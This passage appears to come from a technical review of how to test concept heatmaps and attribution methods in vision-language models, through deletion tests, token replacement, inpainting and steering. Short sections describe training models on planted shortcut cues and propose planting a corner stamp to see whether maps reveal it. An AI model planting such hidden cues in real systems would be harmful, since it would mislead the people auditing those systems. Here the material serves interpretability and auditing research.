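These readers saw one score per concept, not a coloured map. A map might help them more, because a bright patch on a hospital tag is easy to spot. It might also falsely reassure them, because someone who has no reason to ask for a "tag" map will look at maps for the expected concepts, and those can look normal.

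### Planted cues in vision-language models

No published study appears to have planted a cue in a vision-language model and tested whether concept maps help people find it. The nearest equivalent is *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026), which tests attribution methods without human readers. It trains two copies of MDETR, a model that answers questions about an image, on grids of coloured shapes. A typical question is how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle.

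In the first training set, all the red squares are to the left of the circle, so a model can count red squares and ignore the rest of the question. In the second, some red squares are elsewhere, so this shortcut fails. The model trained on the first set answered every question correctly on images of that kind, but only 49% on images like those in the second. It still scored 100% on questions that required no spatial reasoning, so the fault was specific to the planted shortcut.

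Belsare and colleagues then measured the share of each attribution map's total intensity that fell on the objects needed for correct reasoning. With a method called MultiViz, the share was about 0.44 for both models, so it could not be used to distinguish them. With MultiSHAP, it was higher for the model using the shortcut (0.69) than for the sound one (0.62), so a user who took a higher share as a sign of better reasoning would have picked the wrong model.

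A "red square" concept map is unlikely to reveal this shortcut, because it could be equally accurate in both models. Both models have to find red squares, but they differ in whether they use the circle and the words "left of".

*SpurLens* (2025) looks for cues that multimodal models learned on their own. It ranks images by whether an object detector finds a suspected cue in them, so the model's answers can be compared with and without the cue. People helped validate it by checking whether the detector had found the right objects, but they did not read heatmaps.

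Concept maps could be tested directly with the same materials. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of an open vision-language model, one of them on data where every image of a certain class has a stamp in the corner, and give each reader concept maps from one of the copies. Some readers would get a "stamp" map and others only maps for the expected concepts. Comparing the groups would show how much the maps depend on someone already knowing what to look for.

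## Interventions on the image and its tokens

The most direct way to test whether a bright patch matters is to remove it and run the model again. A researcher can paint over the patch's pixels or replace its token inside the model. With either method, the result depends on what the researcher measures, because removing a patch can lower a concept score without changing the model's answer.

### Deletion and insertion tests

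Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the patches from the highest value on the map to the lowest.
2. Paint the top group grey, run the classifier and record the probability of the class.
3. Repeat with the next group until the whole image is grey.
4. Plot the probability against the share removed and compute the area under the curve.

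The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the groups in the same order. A map that ranks the patches well gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. The table shows invented probabilities of "dog" for one photograph.

| Share of patches removed or restored | Deletion, map's order | Deletion, random order | Insertion, map's order | Insertion, random order |
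|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Each area is the area under the straight lines that join the points. For deletion in the map's order, it is 0.2 × (0.90/2 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0/2) = 0.19.

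*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) discusses a photograph of an albatross with a deletion score of 0.27, and takes this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognising the bird. That reading is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. The score also depends on the classifier's initial confidence, so halving every probability would halve the score without making the map any better.

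Marking unexpected evidence that the classifier relies on, such as the road beneath a car, improves a map's score on these tests, whereas it would not in a comparison with human outlines.

For models that write text, researchers usually track the probability of the model's own response. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and rescales the results using the original image and a blank one as reference points, which makes images with different starting values easier to compare. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) blurs the selected regions in up to 20 groups and reruns the image encoder after each group. It ranks the regions by the size of their attribution, ignoring the sign. On a red and blue map, this rule would remove the deepest reds and blues together, and their effects could cancel out.

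### Deletion scores for a concept direction

Goldberg and colleagues ran both tests on attribution maps for concepts. The table gives their scores on COCO for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, with either the general concept direction or the average of the image's own SuperActivators as the target.

| Method | Insertion, general direction | Insertion, SuperActivators | Deletion, general direction | Deletion, SuperActivators |
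|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.397 | 0.438 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| SHAP | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| MFABA | 0.401 | 0.443 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The SuperActivator target gave higher insertion scores than the other target in all 32 combinations of four methods and eight datasets, four of which are text. Its deletion scores were lower in 29 combinations and equal to three decimal places in the other three. With either target, insertion scores on the surface materials in OpenSurfaces were about half as high as on COCO.

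These scores measure how the interventions change the concept score, which is the average cosine similarity between the tokens and the target. They don't measure effects on the model's answer, because the tests never ask the model a question.

The two targets are also hard to compare, because each test measures similarity to its own target. An image's tokens are probably more similar to an average of some of them than to a general direction, so using the average could raise the insertion score even if the ranking is no better.

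Goldberg and colleagues report no deletion or insertion scores for the raw concept map. If a researcher removed the highest-scoring tokens at the layer where the map was made, part of the drop in the mean score would be guaranteed, because average scores would replace high ones whether or not the tokens show the concept.

### Replacing tokens with an average

To test how visual tokens affect the answer, Neo and colleagues replaced some of them with an average token computed from 50,000 ImageNet images. They chose an average because it keeps the typical vector length of a visual token, which is usually much greater than that of a text token. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 in all, reversed 51% of correct yes-or-no answers about the object. Replacing the 40 tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients reversed 36%, and replacing 40 random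 tokens reversed none.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues used the same method in a later study of two LLaVA-1.5 models and InternVL-3.5. They asked each model to list the objects in a COCO photograph, choosing from COCO's categories, and checked whether the list included a particular object. In a separate prompt, they asked for the object's bounding box and averaged the success rate over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They replaced the tokens just before the language model processed them. The table shows the results for LLaVA-7B.

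| Tokens replaced | Share of all tokens | Object named | Box correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% | 35.3% |
| Object | 8% | 19.4% | 5.9% |
| Object without its outer ring | 3% | 55.3% | 31.7% |
| Object plus one ring around it | 14% | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| Highest by integrated gradients | 8% | 44.0% | 15.8% |
| Highest by integrated gradients | 32% | 29.1% | 2.8% |
| Random | 8% | 56.6% | 35.1% |
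| High-norm | 1% | 59.5% | 35.1% |

The attribution map was much better than chance at locating the tokens that mattered for naming, but much worse than the object's outline. Replacing 8% of the tokens lowered LLaVA-7B's naming score by 14 points when they were the map's highest-ranked tokens and by 39 points when they were the object's own. Even replacing the map's top 32% lowered the score less than replacing the object's tokens.

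The pattern was the same in the other models. In LLaVA-13B, replacing the object's tokens reduced how often the model named the object from 65.3% to 31.4%, while replacing the same share of tokens selected with integrated gradients reduced it to 49.2%. In InternVL-3.5, replacing the object's tokens reduced the rate from 83.3% to 33.2%, but replacing a slightly larger share selected with integrated gradients reduced it only to 71.0%. The effects had the same order in a repeat on Pascal VOC.

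One likely reason is that an object's tokens duplicate one another. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed only the tokens inside a shrunken outline of the object, leaving its outer ring in place, LLaVA-7B named the object almost as often as before. For small objects, the shrunken outline may contain no tokens at all, which would also weaken the effect. Integrated gradients assign a value to each token separately, so the tokens with the highest values may be scattered, and removing them may leave enough of the object for the model to name it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also ranked tokens by the magnitude of these values, so some of the tokens they chose may have counted against the correct answer. This ranking is probably not the whole explanation, because Neo and colleagues chose the tokens with the highest scores and still found the object's tokens more important.

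Removing a small image region that a concept map marks in red may leave the model's output unchanged even if the model uses the concept. If the red covers only the middle of a dog, for example, the model may still recognize the dog from the parts that remain.

Replacing the high-norm tokens did not hurt object naming. The small number of tokens replaced doesn't fully explain this, because replacing the 1% of tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered naming to 52.7%. LLaVA is therefore unlikely to get the object's name from a high-norm token that appears red on plain background.

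Two of the paper's other experiments show that asking the model for a box tests location better than asking it for a name. Shuffling all the visual tokens raised LLaVA-7B's naming accuracy to 62.4% but lowered its box accuracy to 1.9%. Removing red tokens and asking for the object's name can therefore show whether those tokens hold the concept, but not whether they are in the right place. In the other experiment, the researchers copied random tokens from the object into the squares around it, and the predicted box grew to match.

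In InternVL-3.5, most objects appear in both the tiles and the shrunken copy of the image. Replacing an object's tokens in only one of them lowered naming accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but replacing its tokens in both lowered it by 50. A removal test on such a model therefore has to remove each red region from both the tiles and the shrunken copy.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the object's tokens in groups of four layers. In LLaVA, blocking this attention in the early and middle layers reduced accuracy, but blocking it in the later layers hardly did. Replacing red tokens at layer 25 might therefore have no effect, because their information has already passed to later tokens. In InternVL-3.5, the largest drop came from blocking attention in the middle to later layers.

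### Erasing the object and keeping its surroundings

A model can often guess an object from its surroundings, such as a fork from the plate and knife beside it. To separate the evidence in the surroundings from the evidence in the object itself, Schaumlöffel and colleagues erased the object from a copy of each photograph and filled the gap with plausible background using the inpainting model LaMa. If the vision-language model still reports the object, the surroundings are enough for that answer, and if it no longer does, the object's own pixels were necessary.

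The models still listed the missing object in 27 to 45% of cases on the edited pictures. When the researchers asked directly whether the object was there, the models answered yes in 56 to 70% of cases. A study that assumed each correct answer came from the object would therefore often be wrong.

The token experiments used only the 2,248 of 6,403 annotated objects that all three models recognised in the original image and failed to recognise after the erasure. It is unclear why LLaVA-7B named only 58.1% of objects chosen this way.

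The filter makes the token results easier to interpret but also favours the object's tokens over the attribution map. In the discarded images, the model may have used the surroundings, in which case a map that marked them would have been correct. The finding that an outline beats integrated gradients therefore applies to images in which the object itself is needed.

LLaVA-7B still named 19.4% of the objects after their tokens were replaced, although it could not name them from the surroundings alone. The encoder had probably copied some information about the objects to other patches before the replacement. The further drop to 11.3% when the ring of neighbouring tokens was also replaced fits this explanation.

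Pairs of original and edited pictures also allow a test in the opposite direction. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran the model on the erased picture, copied in the output of one attention head from the run on the original, and computed

(P_erased − P_patched) / (P_erased − P_original),

where P is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the correct answer is to the model. A value of 1 means that the copied output restores the answer completely, and 0 means that it has no effect. In 50 images, only a few heads had large values. Copying the hidden states of the red patches instead would turn this into an insertion test for a concept map.

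### The objection that masked images are unfamiliar

A model may fail on an image full of grey squares because it has never seen anything like it, rather than because the evidence is missing. Masking can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval region on a blank canvas may look like a balloon. They used blur for insertion to avoid sharp edges, but not for deletion, because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) concentrates on small removals, before damage to the image dominates the result, but these may leave too much of the object in place.

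**Retraining** accustoms a classifier to images with missing pixels. In a test by Hooker and colleagues, researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on the result. If the new classifier does much worse, the missing pixels held useful information. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) describes and applies this test. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still recommends either this test or insertion and deletion.

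Testing each share of removed pixels requires another training run, which is rarely practical for a large vision-language model. The result also describes the retrained model, which may rely on different parts of the image from the original. If the original recognised boats by their hulls and the retrained model learns to use the water, accuracy may hardly fall, even though a map that marked the hulls was right about the original. Phang and colleagues similarly warn that maps made with a pool of classifiers that keep training on masked images show what classifiers in general could use and may not explain a particular one.

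**Average tokens** need no retraining and little computation. They seem to do little damage by themselves, since replacing a random 8% of LLaVA-7B's tokens lowered its naming score by only 1.5 points. But those tokens were scattered, whereas replacing an object's tokens creates a solid block of about 46 identical vectors, which no real image would produce. A fairer control would replace a block of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. Average tokens also don't remove information about the object that the encoder has already copied to other patches.

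**Inpainting** removes the object before the encoder runs, so no information about it can spread to other tokens, and the result looks like an ordinary photograph. However, the inpainting model has to generate the missing background and may leave a shadow or other traces. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) checks whether inpainting itself changes the answers by running a reconstruction that removes nothing. Inpainting works better for whole objects than for arbitrary patches, because if the heatmap's red region covers only half a dog, the model may fill in the missing half.

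No single method fully answers the objection, but the methods have different weaknesses. If replacing tokens with average ones and inpainting the image both change the model's answer, the change is less likely to be due to the strangeness of the edited input.

### Testing red against blue

A concept map needs a removal test that compares its red patches with its blue ones and with patches chosen at random:

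1. Choose a question that should depend on the concept, and keep the images that the model answers correctly.
2. Remove the k highest-scoring patches and ask the question again.
3. Return to the original image and remove the k lowest-scoring patches. Do the same with k random patches, using several random draws.
4. Compare how often the answer changes and how much the probability of the original answer falls.
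5. Erase only an object that often accompanies the concept, leave the concept in place, and ask again.

The test should remove the same number of patches, k, for each colour, because removing more patches usually does more damage. The random patches should include blocks shaped like the red region. The test should also record the probability of "yes", because the blue patches may contain evidence against the concept. Removing them could make "yes" more likely without changing an answer that is already "yes".

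Suppose a "person" map of kitchen photographs marks people in red, along with jars and pans, and the model is asked whether each picture contains a person. Removing the red patches changes 60% of the correct answers, compared with 6% for blue patches and 5% for random ones. The red patches clearly affect the answers, but this result doesn't show whether the people or the pans are responsible. Erasing the people and the pans separately can show this, provided the researcher records both the answer and the concept scores on the rest of the image.

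| Edit | If the "person" scores fall | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the pans, keep the person | The scores depend on pans | The model relies on pans |
| Erase the person, keep the pans | The scores depend on the person | The model relies on the person |

If removing the pans lowers the scores but doesn't change the answer, the direction responds to something that appears alongside people, but the model can answer this question without it.

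The effect of replacing image tokens can depend on the question asked about the picture. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the tokens of one of two objects in photographs of household scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at drawing a box around that object fell from 84.5% to 19.6%, but its accuracy at identifying the two objects' relative position, such as left of or behind, fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. LLaVA-7B's accuracy on the second task also barely changed, but it started at 24.8% on four-choice questions, no better than guessing.

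Liu and colleagues conclude that the model can judge spatial relations without locating objects precisely. The block of average tokens may also have helped the model by marking roughly where the missing object was. When they also replaced the surrounding ring of tokens, accuracy on spatial relations fell to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens. A red region that seems unimportant for one question may therefore matter for another.

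None of the studies covered here has carried out the whole test. *AnswerMap* (2026) comes closest to comparing red patches with random ones. It deletes the region its map marks, asks the question again, and checks whether the answer changes more often than when a random region of the same size is deleted. But its maps come from the model's answers rather than from a concept direction. Schaumlöffel and colleagues included random tokens and erased objects, but they chose the other tokens by human outlines, vector length or integrated gradients, and they erased the object itself rather than something that accompanies it. Goldberg and colleagues started from concept directions, but they measured the effect on the concept score. None of these studies removed the blue patches of a concept map separately.

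## Interventions on the concept direction

Replacing a token removes all the information in it, so a changed answer doesn't show which part mattered. A more selective test changes only the component of the token's hidden state along a concept direction.

### Steering, ablation and swapping

Let v be a concept direction of length one. Steering adds a fixed amount c of it to a token's hidden state:

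h ← h + c v.

Directional ablation removes a share f of what the token already has along v:

h ← h − f (h · v) v.

With f = 1, the token's concept score drops to zero, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same. Researchers can also swap concepts by moving a token's component along direction a onto direction b:

h ← h − (h · a) a + (h · a) b.

The table applies each operation to two invented tokens, assuming that the "red" and "blue" directions are perpendicular.

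| Operation | Flower token: "red", "blue" | Background token: "red", "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Steer towards "blue" with c = 3 | 6, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ablate "red" | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Swap "red" for "blue" | 0, 7 | 0, 0 |

Steering changes each token by the same amount, regardless of its score. Ablation and swapping change a token in proportion to its score, so they mainly affect the tokens with the deepest colours on a concept heatmap.

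If steering changes the answer, later layers respond to the direction. This doesn't show that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use, because the added amount may be larger than anything a real image produces. Ablation tests that reliance, but if the answer doesn't change, the model may have the same information along other directions.

Janizek and colleagues avoid large pushes by computing how fast the log-probability of an answer changes with an infinitesimal push along v. To check this measure, they fine-tuned copies of OpenFlamingo-4B on synthetic images so that the copies depended to different degrees on features such as colour or shape. For six of eight pairs of features, the measure correlated above 0.6 with the true effect of the feature. It failed for the other two pairs, which concerned position (top or bottom, left or right).

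They also built a deliberately misleading test, in which a feature that had counted against a label during fine-tuning appeared with that label in the audit images. The derivative had the right sign in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations with the model's output. These directions came from the last token of the prompt, so the result supports the derivative as a test of whether the model uses a concept but doesn't validate any heatmap.

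### Steering emotions

Xing and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL-8B on images of faces whose emotion it had already identified correctly. They added an emotion direction at every visual token, with c set to half the average length of a hidden state in that layer. The table shows the average change in log-probability for the added emotion and for the other five.

| Direction | Added emotion | Other emotions |
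|---|---|---|
| Emotion direction from faces | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| The same, one fifth as strong | +1.66 | −0.33 |
| The same, subtracted at full strength | −4.69 | +1.21 |
| Emotion direction from stories | +4.77 | −1.09 |
| Random direction | +0.19 | +0.24 |

Assuming natural logarithms, a rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140. The random directions of equal length had almost no effect, so the size of the intervention alone can't explain the rise. InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3 showed the same pattern with smaller changes.

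Adding an emotion's direction can greatly raise the probability of that emotion without changing the model's answer, because the probability may start near zero. In a test on 3,500 photographs, adding the disgust direction made the model answer "disgust" for 32 of them. The other five directions made the model answer with the matching emotion for 14 to 60% of the images tested.

The effect is fairly specific to emotion. On a second set of faces, steering changed 47% of the model's emotion predictions but only 2% of its gender predictions. The share of emotion predictions that changed ranged from 13% for disgust to 79% for anger. Steering also affected the related judgment of whether a scene was safe. Anger and fear steering made the model more likely to call a scene dangerous, and happiness steering made it more likely to call it safe.

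Steering also changed the model's explanations. Without steering, the model described one person as uncomfortable or possibly sick. When Xing and colleagues added the happiness direction, it described the same person as happy and cited a gentle smile. A model's explanation of which facial features it used is therefore poor evidence about what its visual tokens contained before steering.

To test whether the model normally relies on these directions, Xing and colleagues ablated them at every visual token. Removing one emotion direction lowered recognition accuracy from 98.6% to 90.2% on average. Removing the five-dimensional space spanned by the differences between all six emotion directions lowered it to 78.1%, while removing a random five-dimensional space left it at 99.0%. Qwen3-VL therefore uses these directions, but it must also have other information about emotion, because it still chose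 correctly among seven options most of the time.

The random space is a weak control, as is a single random direction, because removing it takes away almost none of a typical hidden state. Removing five directions for another property of faces, such as age or hair colour, would be a stronger control.

### Steering colours and shapes

Savietto and colleagues applied the swap formula at every visual token. In one example, swapping "red" for "blue" made Qwen2.5-VL fluently describe a red rose as blue, although the picture was unchanged. They then made 300 swaps on 60 photographs and counted how often the model reported the new colour.

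| How they found the directions | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Classifier, restricted to the main axes of variation | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Difference of means | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The differences of means worked on photographs with varied light, even though all the directions came from synthetic shapes in one exact shade per colour. The classifiers failed in two of the models, which fits the earlier distinction between directions for reading a concept and directions for writing it.

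Savietto and colleagues also made directions for 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square". In this stricter test, the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and still report a third object correctly. Swaps using differences of means succeeded in 78.1% of cases for Qwen, 75.3% for Gemma and 35.9% for InternVL, while those using the plain classifiers succeeded in at most 2%. The correct reports of the third object are some evidence that the swap acted on the right part of the scene, but the swap was applied at every token, so the experiment doesn't show which tokens were responsible.

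Differences of means don't always steer better than classifiers. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou et al., 2026) compared several kinds of direction in Qwen3-VL-4B using ordinary photographs. The next table shows how often each kind identified an object's colour from four options, and how often steering the object's tokens with it changed the model's answer to the target colour. All the methods except the word vectors used 16 photographs per colour.

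| Direction | Identifies the colour | Steers the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | 49.4% | 19.8% |
| Linear classifier | 55.0% | 26.0% |
| Word vectors | 51.7% | 6.8% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 72.5% | 83.5% |

With 256 photographs per colour, the classifier's lead over class means in steering widened to 57.0% versus 39.8%. The training images may explain why this ranking differs from Savietto and colleagues'. Synthetic images of a single shape differ in little besides colour, whereas in photographs yellow appears with objects such as taxis and bananas, so the mean for yellow also includes features of those objects. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) addresses this for real objects by subtracting the average state for ordinary images, such as a yellow banana, from the average for copies with an altered colour.

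Steering with the word vectors hardly ever worked, even though they identified colours about as well as the classifier. A map made with them could therefore look as good as one made with the classifier, so a good-looking map does not guarantee that steering with the same vectors will work.

Decoder-as-a-Probe instead derives directions from the model's answers. It asks the model a question such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" and computes how the scores of possible answers change with the object's visual tokens. The gradient of the difference between the "pink" and "yellow" scores gives the direction for steering from yellow to pink. If the model is roughly linear, no other change of the same size to the tokens raises that difference more, so good steering partly follows from how the direction is defined. However, the steering tests used a different wording of the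 question from the one used to compute the direction. These directions can also be used to score single patches, but they depend on the question asked.

### A correct map beside a wrong answer

A model can also encode the right concept and still answer wrongly. *VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding such cases. The tool applies a sparse autoencoder to the patches in CLIP's encoder and gives more weight to features on patches that the text attends to. Users can then set features to zero and rerun the model. They may have to zero a whole group of features, because closely related ones can carry the same concept.

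The paper describes three errors or ambiguities in LLaVA-NeXT-8B:

- **A cup in a gloved hand.** Asked whether the cup was on a surface or a hand, the model said it was on a surface, although glove features were active and the model attended to the hand. When the question mentioned "a hand with a mitten", the answer was correct.
- **An elderly person with a walker.** The model said the person was sitting. Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing".
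- **A drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit.** The model described a duck, although rabbit features were also active. Removing the duck features and strengthening the rabbit features changed the description to a rabbit.

In the first case, a heatmap for "glove" would have been correct even though the model's answer was wrong. The new wording may have helped the model use what it had encoded, as Lim and colleagues suggest, but it also described one option in more detail. Asking the reworded question about a cup on a table would show whether the wording alone makes the model more likely to choose that option. In the walker case, by contrast, a misleading concept was active and affected the answer. Each case is a single image, so they show that these failures occur but not how often.

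Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often the visual tokens contained evidence for the right answer when LLaVA-1.6-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered a question about an object's colour, material or shape. Their probe combines the word-rank scores described earlier across all layers of the language model. It counts evidence as present only if it detects both the object and the correct property. The best version of the probe ranked a true case above a false one 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen.

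The probe found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To allow for mistakes by the probe, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence is really there, p the share in which the probe finds none, and r the chance that it finds none when there is none. Errors without evidence contribute (1 − μ)r to p, so

p ≥ (1 − μ) r, and therefore μ ≥ 1 − p/r.

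Nobody can measure r directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object and took the share of errors in which the probe then found nothing as a lower bound on r. This bound was 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They derived an upper bound similarly, by blurring everything except the object, but the blurring barely improved detection, so the upper bound is not very informative.

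The lower bound assumes that r is at least as high as the rate with noise, about 0.69 for LLaVA. This assumption could fail if the probe guesses a property from the object. It might report "yellow" for any banana, even when the tokens contain nothing about that banana's colour. Noise hides the banana as well as its colour, so the probe would more often find nothing with noise than on a clear image without colour evidence. If r were 0.5, LLaVA's lower bound would fall to about 69%.

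The probe's task is also easier than the model's, because the researchers specify which box to examine and which property to look for. "Encoded" here means only that a probe given this information can recover the property, even if the model could not easily have done so.

Veikherman and colleagues tested their explanation by making the text attend more to the object's box. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their explanation. But three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention to the object is probably only part of the problem.

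Even if the true share is well below these estimates, a concept map that is bright in the right place does not guarantee a right answer. For example, a "red" map can correctly highlight the lamp of a traffic light while the model answers that the light is green.

### Why steering every patch does not validate a map

Adding c v to every visual token raises every dot product by c. If the map subtracts the image's average or scales the colours to each image, it looks the same before and after. The model's answer may change from "fear" to "anger" while the red and blue regions of both maps stay in place at the steered layer.

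A simple linear model shows why the map plays no part in the result. Let sᵢ be patch i's concept score and gᵢ the change in the answer's score when sᵢ rises by 1. Steering every patch by c changes the answer's score by

c Σ gᵢ,

which doesn't contain sᵢ at all. Ablating every patch changes it by

−Σ gᵢ sᵢ,

which does.

Suppose two models produce the same "happiness" map, which gives the mouth a score of 6, the eyes 4, and a curtain and a wall −1 each. In the face-sensitive model, g is 0.4 for the mouth and eyes and 0.1 for the curtain and wall. In the background-sensitive model, the two values are swapped.

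| Intervention | Face-sensitive model | Background-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 at every patch | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Add 2 at the red patches | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Add 2 at the blue patches | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Ablate at every patch | −3.8 | −0.2 |
| Ablate at the red patches | −4.0 | −1.0 |
| Ablate at the blue patches | +0.2 | +0.8 |

Steering every patch gives the same result for both models, although the red patches matter much more in one of them. Ablating every patch distinguishes the two models in this case, but it still measures only the total effect, and large effects at different patches can cancel out.

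Xing and colleagues' emotion directions from stories and from faces steered Qwen3-VL almost equally well, although the two point in quite different directions. Successful steering would therefore support two maps that disagree.

Adding the directions to the text tokens just before the answer raised the added emotion by 4.73 and lowered the others by 1.95, nearly the same result as adding them to the visual tokens. Later layers evidently respond to the direction even when no patch has changed. The effect was strongest when the question was about the person in the picture, but it also appeared when the question was about the assistant or someone who wasn't in the image.

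### Steering only part of the image

The missing step is to steer or ablate the direction only at the red patches and, in a separate run, only at the blue ones. If the red patches supply the concept, ablating the direction there should lower the probability of an answer that depends on the concept, while ablating it at an equal number of other patches should have little effect. Steering the same sets of patches with a fixed c shows whether the model is more sensitive to the direction at some patches than at others.

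Several studies have steered only part of an image, but they chose that part by the object's location. De Senneville and colleagues used a photograph of a man ironing on the back of a car and steered the tokens of a single taxi from yellow to pink. The model then mentioned a pink taxi when asked what was unusual about the scene. When they removed the "blurry" direction from a taxi, the model described the taxi as having stopped.

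De Senneville and colleagues' steering also disturbed other properties less than the alternatives did. When every method was set to a 40% success rate on yes-or-no questions about attributes, the model changed its name for the object in 4.7% of cases with their directions, 16.8% with classifiers and 19.7% with class means. But they did not steer the background for comparison. Their derivation assumes that background tokens don't affect the answer, which is part of what comparing red and blue patches would test.

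Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer by comparing the object's patches with the whole image. They tried to remove one object from the model's description of each of 100 photographs, and a language model judged the results. They tested two sets of directions, one from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's whole-image tokens and one from their own method, VISTA, which retrains the connector so that visual tokens fit a sparse autoencoder trained on text.

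| Directions and image encoder | Steered patches | Removed, no invented details | Removed, with invented details | Still described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP autoencoder, CLIP | All | 11 | 84 | 5 |
| CLIP autoencoder, CLIP | Object's box | 24 | 23 | 53 |
| VISTA, CLIP | Object's box | 18 | 4 | 78 |
| VISTA, DINOv2 | Object's box | 47 | 49 | 4 |

With the CLIP autoencoder, steering the whole image removed the object from 95 descriptions, but steering only the box around the object removed it from 47. So even when steering the whole image works, steering only the object's patches may not. Part of the difference may come from the smaller total change, since the box covered at most 30% of the image. Steering an equal number of patches outside the box would have separated the effect of location from that of size.

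The encoder made a large difference. With VISTA and a small Gemma language model, the patch with the highest score for an object lay inside its box 92.7% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20.1% with CLIP. Steering the box also worked far better with DINOv2, as expected if DINOv2's tokens keep more of the information about an object at the object's location. The result may therefore not hold for the many models that use CLIP, or for models whose connector has not been retrained.

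Kravets and colleagues also steered concepts that have no outline in an image, such as danger. When they added a "danger" direction to the patches of a dog, the model changed its answer about whether the dog was safe to approach. This shows that adding the direction to the dog's patches can affect the answer, but not that those patches already represented danger or that adding it to patches of the floor would have worked less well.

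*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* computes a direction that marks an object as the one the prompt asks about. In one photograph, the researchers subtracted this direction from the tokens of the correct object and added it to those of another, and the model's answer switched to the other object. The direction represents relevance to the question rather than a visual concept, but the same procedure would work with a direction for "sadness" or "person".

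None of these studies chose the patches by their concept scores and compared red with blue. Anyone who does so has to settle some details first. Ablation hardly changes a patch with a score near zero, so a weak effect there is partly guaranteed, which is why the fixed push is also necessary. Zero may itself be an unusual score if the hidden states share a large common component. In that case, it is safer to set the score to that of an average token m:

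h ← h − ((h − m) · v) v.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models*, steered Qwen3-VL-4B one layer at a time and found the largest effects on emotion in layers 16 to 22. They report that the model gathers emotional cues from the image into the question's tokens in these middle layers. As with replacing tokens, an ablation after these layers may come too late to affect the answer. An ablation well before them could also fail, because attention may copy the concept back from patches that the researcher left alone. Repeating the ablation at every layer from the chosen one onwards would prevent this.

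Even a clear result would be evidence about the direction, not about whether its label is accurate. The earlier "boat" direction also responds to water, so ablating red patches of sea could make the model stop reporting a boat. In that case, the model would have been using the water in those patches as evidence of a boat.
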